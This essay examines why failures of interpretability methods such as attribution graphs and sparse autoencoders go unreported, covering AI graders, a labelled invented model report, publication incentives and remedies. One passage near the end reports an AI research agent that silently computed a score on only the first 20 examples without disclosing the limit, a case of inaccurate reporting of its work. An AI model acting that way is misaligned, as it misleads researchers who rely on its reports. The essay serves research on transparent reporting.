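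AI readers can be inconsistent too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an automated system labelled the same feature five times, each time from a different random draw of text. The labels ranged from "Biographical information, often including names" to "Specific names, places, or technical terms". One score for how well the label predicted the feature's activity varied from −0.47 to 0.53. This one example may not be typical, but it is a good reason to repeat each automated judgement with different examples and report how much the verdicts vary.

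Researchers don't need a perfect AI reader, because they can correct for its errors if people also read a random subset of the graphs. Suppose people can explain a share *p* of all graphs. If the AI reader accepts a share *t* of the graphs that people can explain and a share *f* of those they cannot, it will accept a share *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* overall. Rearranging gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

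For example, suppose an AI reader accepts 40% of the graphs, and the human check shows that it accepts 90% of the explainable graphs and 20% of the others. The real success rate is then (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%, rather than the 40% the researchers would have reported without the check.

The correction can't be more accurate than the human check it relies on. If people read 100 graphs and can explain 29 of them, the estimate of *t* is based on only 29 cases. The researchers also need to repeat the check when they change the AI model, the type of graph or the kind of prompt. Newer models probably read graphs better than those in these studies, but measuring the improvement would still require a human check.

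The same check would be useful for completeness and replacement scores. Researchers could have people read a random subset of the graphs for the 260 prompts and record how often they can explain a graph with a given score. If high-scoring graphs turned out to be much easier to explain, researchers could use the scores to estimate failure rates with little effort.

### A model report

A complete report can fit on less than a page. The study below is invented, and it counts disputed graphs and prompts without a graph as failures.

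| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | English questions from a public collection of 100,000 chatbot conversations |
| Filter | Questions of up to 100 tokens, which leaves 31,400 |
| Sample | 120 questions; seed published before the researchers computed any graphs |
| Output token | A random token from the first sentence of the model's answer |
| Criterion | Both readers find a path within two hours that explains the choice of token, and an intervention on it has the predicted effect |
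| Readers | Two, working separately; neither helped to develop the method |
| No graph, because the program ran out of memory | 6 |
| Neither reader could explain the graph | 64 |
| Only one reader could explain the graph | 14 |
| Both readers could explain the graph, but the intervention failed | 9 |
| Success | 27 |
| **Failure rate** | **93 of 120, or 78% (95% interval: 69% to 84%)** |
| If all 14 disputed graphs counted as successes | 79 of 120, or 66% |
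| Agreement between readers | 100 of 114 graphs, or 88% |
| Reading time | 290 hours for both readers together |
| Featured example | The successful graph with the median completeness score |
| Published data | All 120 prompts, the 114 graphs, both readers' notes and every intervention result |

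## Why successes are shown more often than failures

A study like the invented one on 120 questions would take its two readers 290 hours and mainly show that the method usually fails. Few researchers would gain much from doing one, so the published record can favor successes even if everyone is honest. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites earlier research that found competition for publications can spread weaker practices without deliberate misconduct.

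Suppose 40 teams each try attribution graphs on a new task and ten get a clear result. If eight of those ten write a paper but only three of the other 30 do, readers will see 11 papers, and eight of them (73%) will report a success. The method worked for only 25% of the teams, but all 11 papers may be accurate.

Researchers rarely record why they left a graph out, so outsiders can't tell how much any one pressure shaped a particular study, although there is better evidence that the pressures exist.

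### Clear examples teach better and cost less

Ameisen and colleagues were explaining a new method, and a reader who is still learning what a supernode is needs a graph that makes sense. Even the successes took work to present, and Ameisen and colleagues write that it is hard to distil their graphs "into a succinct story".

Earlier tools had the same problem. Feature visualisations, for example, are images that show what makes a neuron in an image classifier respond. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, visualisations that aren't cherry-picked are often abstract and strange-looking, which makes them poor teaching examples.

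This is a good reason to open a paper with a success, but a much weaker reason to leave out the number of failures.

Time is another reason failures are shown less often. A researcher can spend two hours on a messy graph and have nothing to write about. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes the shortage of published negative results partly to the time it takes to write a paper, which researchers could spend on other work. Whoever writes up a failure gives up that time, but most of the benefit goes to other teams, which can avoid repeating the failure.

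Reporting a single failed attribution graph does little even for other researchers, since hardly anyone else will want to trace the same sentence. Messy graphs become useful mainly when someone counts them together, so a researcher who drops them one at a time may never feel that anything worth reporting is missing.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be rational because finding a record of a failure was harder than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this by making such records easy to search and summarise. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says that AI agents could write up their own negative results quickly and cheaply. But it warns that an institution would still get nothing in return for sharing a failure that was expensive to discover, and suggests charging a licence fee when others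 use the information.

### Reviewers and readers reward findings

*Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, says that negative results go unpublished across the sciences because journals reject them, other researchers seldom cite them, and funders prefer positive outcomes.

Psychology offers a useful comparison because some of its journals accept registered reports, which are chosen for publication before the results are known. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. That is 24 positive papers for every negative one among standard papers, and about 0.8 among registered reports. If both groups tested equally promising ideas and differed only in selection, a positive result would have to be about 31 times as likely as a negative one to be published in a standard paper.

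The true ratio is probably lower. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and in standard papers some probably turn a negative result into a positive one by analysing the data in several ways. Even so, such a large gap is very likely due at least partly to what journals reward.

Machine learning papers also reported successes more often than failures before attribution graphs existed. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. The full papers may be more balanced, since abstracts contain only what researchers choose to put first. But the review also found statistical evidence that negative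 results were going unpublished or being reported as positive.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability, but researchers have described the field's publishing incentives. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) says that a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, without showing that the method is useful. It also points out that interpretability has no agreed benchmarks. In most of machine learning, benchmarks show when a new method doesn't beat the old one. An attribution-graph paper with one good example and no failure rate doesn't look incomplete, because reviewers have no standard number to ask for.

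Researchers get even less credit for checking other people's work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls this "cleaning work" that brings little prestige, especially when it concerns a small part of a paper, and notes that researchers face deadlines to publish novel results.

### What a laboratory gains from a striking result

Anthropic's public pages show several ways a finding can be useful to a laboratory. Anthropic introduces its interpretability team through headline results, such as a "mental workspace" inside Claude. *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) includes a section on open roles in the team alongside its research notes. Anthropic's post about the release of its circuit-tracing code refers readers to an essay by its chief executive on the urgency of interpretability research.

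Laboratories normally promote their best work, as universities do. A graph of Claude planning a rhyme can help with recruitment, reputation and the case for more research, while a graph full of error nodes helps with none of them. The work that laboratories promote to the public will therefore be mostly successes. This promotion is not evidence that anyone picked a prompt to attract recruits or support.

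This might help explain why the one-quarter success rate is in the Haiku paper but not in Anthropic's announcement, though wanting to keep a blog post short would explain it just as well.

### Who reviewed the March 2025 papers

Both papers appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's own website for interpretability research, and neither mentions formal peer review. However, the acknowledgments in both list the same 35 people, from inside and outside Anthropic, who gave feedback on an early version.

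Some of these readers of the drafts had serious doubts about the underlying technology. Six of them were among the eight people who wrote a Google DeepMind report, published the day before the two papers, that was pessimistic about sparse autoencoders and related tools, including transcoders. Callum McDougall, another of the eight, also co-wrote the Haiku paper.

The early readers' comments are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked for a count of failed prompts or whether the first draft included the one-quarter figure. Early readers also have less power than journal reviewers, who can recommend that an editor reject a paper.

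This style of research once had a more open review process. According to the home page of the Transformer Circuits Thread, such work would previously have gone to Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles. Distill (2018) described running peer review through a public issue tracker, where readers could follow the exchange between reviewers and authors. In its instructions, the journal asked authors to "be transparent about any weaknesses" and supplied a worksheet for reviewers. But volunteers ran Distill, and it cited their burnout when it announced its hiatus.

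Formal review might not have produced a failure rate anyway, since Hanna and colleagues' conference paper on the *circuit-tracer* library doesn't give one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, and a later paper that found both were partly right.

### Pressures in the other direction

Researchers can also gain from admitting failures. Lindsey and colleagues volunteered their success rate, and they write that knowing the specific limits of their method "may serve as a roadmap for future research". Ameisen and colleagues likewise hope their failed examples will motivate new work. In March 2025, Anthropic published graphs that failed because they treat attention as fixed. A month later, it posted an update on its progress in studying attention.

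The incentive to report failures mostly favours those that someone can explain. Each failed graph that Ameisen and colleagues published illustrates a known weakness, and so suggests something to fix. A graph that is a mess for no obvious reason doesn't suggest a next project, and is much easier to leave out.

Open tools also discourage exaggeration, because a laboratory that overstates what its method can do risks embarrassment when outsiders try it. They do so only partly, since outsiders can't trace Haiku. In their joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviours and mechanisms in the small open models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Someone who gets a dull or messy graph from a small model can't tell whether Haiku's graph for the same prompt would be better.

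Follow-up papers can also earn credit for finding limits, as those by Jacopin and by Hanna and Ameisen did for the rhyming-couplet result.

The clearest change has been in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's internal activity into features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues could name only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. They then tested SAEs on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper.

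*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the lead authors signed "Subhash and Josh", describes how close they came to writing a more positive paper. At first, SAE classifiers that used only the last token of a text beat the standard ones 2.2% of the time. When they let the SAE classifiers use every token, this rose to 19.6%. When they let the standard classifiers do the same, it fell to 8.7%, so a team that had stopped after the second test could have reported a success in good faith. They write that such reversals were discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!", but that they came to see a rigorous negative result as an important contribution.

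In the Google DeepMind report *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity were nearly perfect. Classifiers restricted to about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

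The team had put a lot of work into SAEs, but it announced that it would give them lower priority and speculated that the whole field had over-invested in them. Smith and colleagues didn't think the material suited a paper, so they released it as a blog post. Informal posts like this make it easier to report a failure. An earlier Google DeepMind update, which also included negative results, credits Anthropic's regular updates as its inspiration. Anthropic still publishes these, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* says that some of the points are too minor to ever become a paper.

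Researchers have continued to publish negative results on SAEs. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where the researchers knew what those features were.

These studies are easier to publish than messy graphs because each compares SAEs with a measurable alternative or a known answer. Readers of the Google DeepMind report learn that they should probably use a simple classifier to detect harmful requests, whereas readers of a messy graph can't tell whether the prompt, the transcoder or the researcher was at fault. This may be why the greater openness about SAEs has not yet led researchers to publish failure rates for attribution graphs. None of the six later publications compared above includes one.

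### What could change the incentives

Several measures could make failures more visible. They differ in who pays for them and in how easily someone could get around them:

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting checklist | Authors, and reviewers who verify the answers | Give vague answers, or count only prompts that reached a late stage |
| Venue for negative results | Organisers, and authors who could be writing a more rewarding paper | Submit harmless failures and keep back the embarrassing ones |
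| Funded replication | Funders, and the original laboratory if the model is private | Retest only the showcase prompts |
| Public log of attempted prompts | Authors, who also reveal what they are working on | Try prompts privately and log only the promising ones |
| Registered report | Authors, who have to wait for approval, and journals, which commit to publishing an unknown result | Run the study first and submit the "plan" afterwards |

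Registered reports are the remedy for selective reporting with the best evidence behind it. In psychology, 96% of standard reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Registered reports would not suit an open-ended search for interesting mechanisms, though, because researchers don't yet know what they will test.

Checklists are common in other fields. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites as precedents MIAME, which sets out what biologists must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, and GRADE, which doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. It gives no figures on whether they reduced selective reporting, and it warns that passing a checklist may make a study seem more rigorous than it is. A question that requires a number, such as how many prompts the researchers tried, is harder to answer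 vaguely than one about whether they avoided cherry-picking.

**Venues for negative results** have a mixed record in machine learning. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) reported that a dedicated online journal had seen little activity in recent years, while a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" had continued at NeurIPS, a major conference. *Reproducibility* recommends more funding for such workshops. Venues are of little use if researchers have no reason to submit to them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes an online platform that would give researchers public credit for negative results, replications and small corrections, but the platform had no users yet.

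In psychology, replications have shown that many published effects do not hold up. In interpretability, Second Look Research aims to replicate studies and release the code. The couplet studies show how much replication can add when it tests more than the original prompt. Repeating only the carrot couplet would have revealed little about how often models plan.

Automation could make some checks much easier. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests an automated system that evaluates interpretability projects by running their code. In one project, an AI research agent had calculated a score on only the first 20 examples without disclosing the limit. The system exposed this because it followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset. The full dataset gave a better score, so the undisclosed choice had made the result look worse. A system like this can detect selection in the code,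 but not prompts that someone rejected before writing any code.

Orgad and colleagues want reviewers to judge interpretability research partly by whether it leads to useful actions, and to expect comparisons with simpler methods. This would make some failures harder to hide. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the surviving work would be "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". Researchers would still have a reason to show only their successes, though success would be defined differently.

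Public logs are the most direct way to supply the missing count of attempts. The closest precedent is clinical trial registration, which lets outsiders see that a trial took place even if nobody publishes its results. Laboratories may not want competitors to see what they are studying, but they could publish a digital fingerprint of the log at the start and the log itself with the paper. Anyone could then check that the two match. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a similar scheme for research proposals by AI agents.

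A log's main weakness is that researchers can try prompts before they start it. The software that computes the graphs could reduce this problem by logging every run automatically. A determined researcher could still use a second copy of the software, but would have to hide the failures on purpose, whereas today researchers only have to leave them out.
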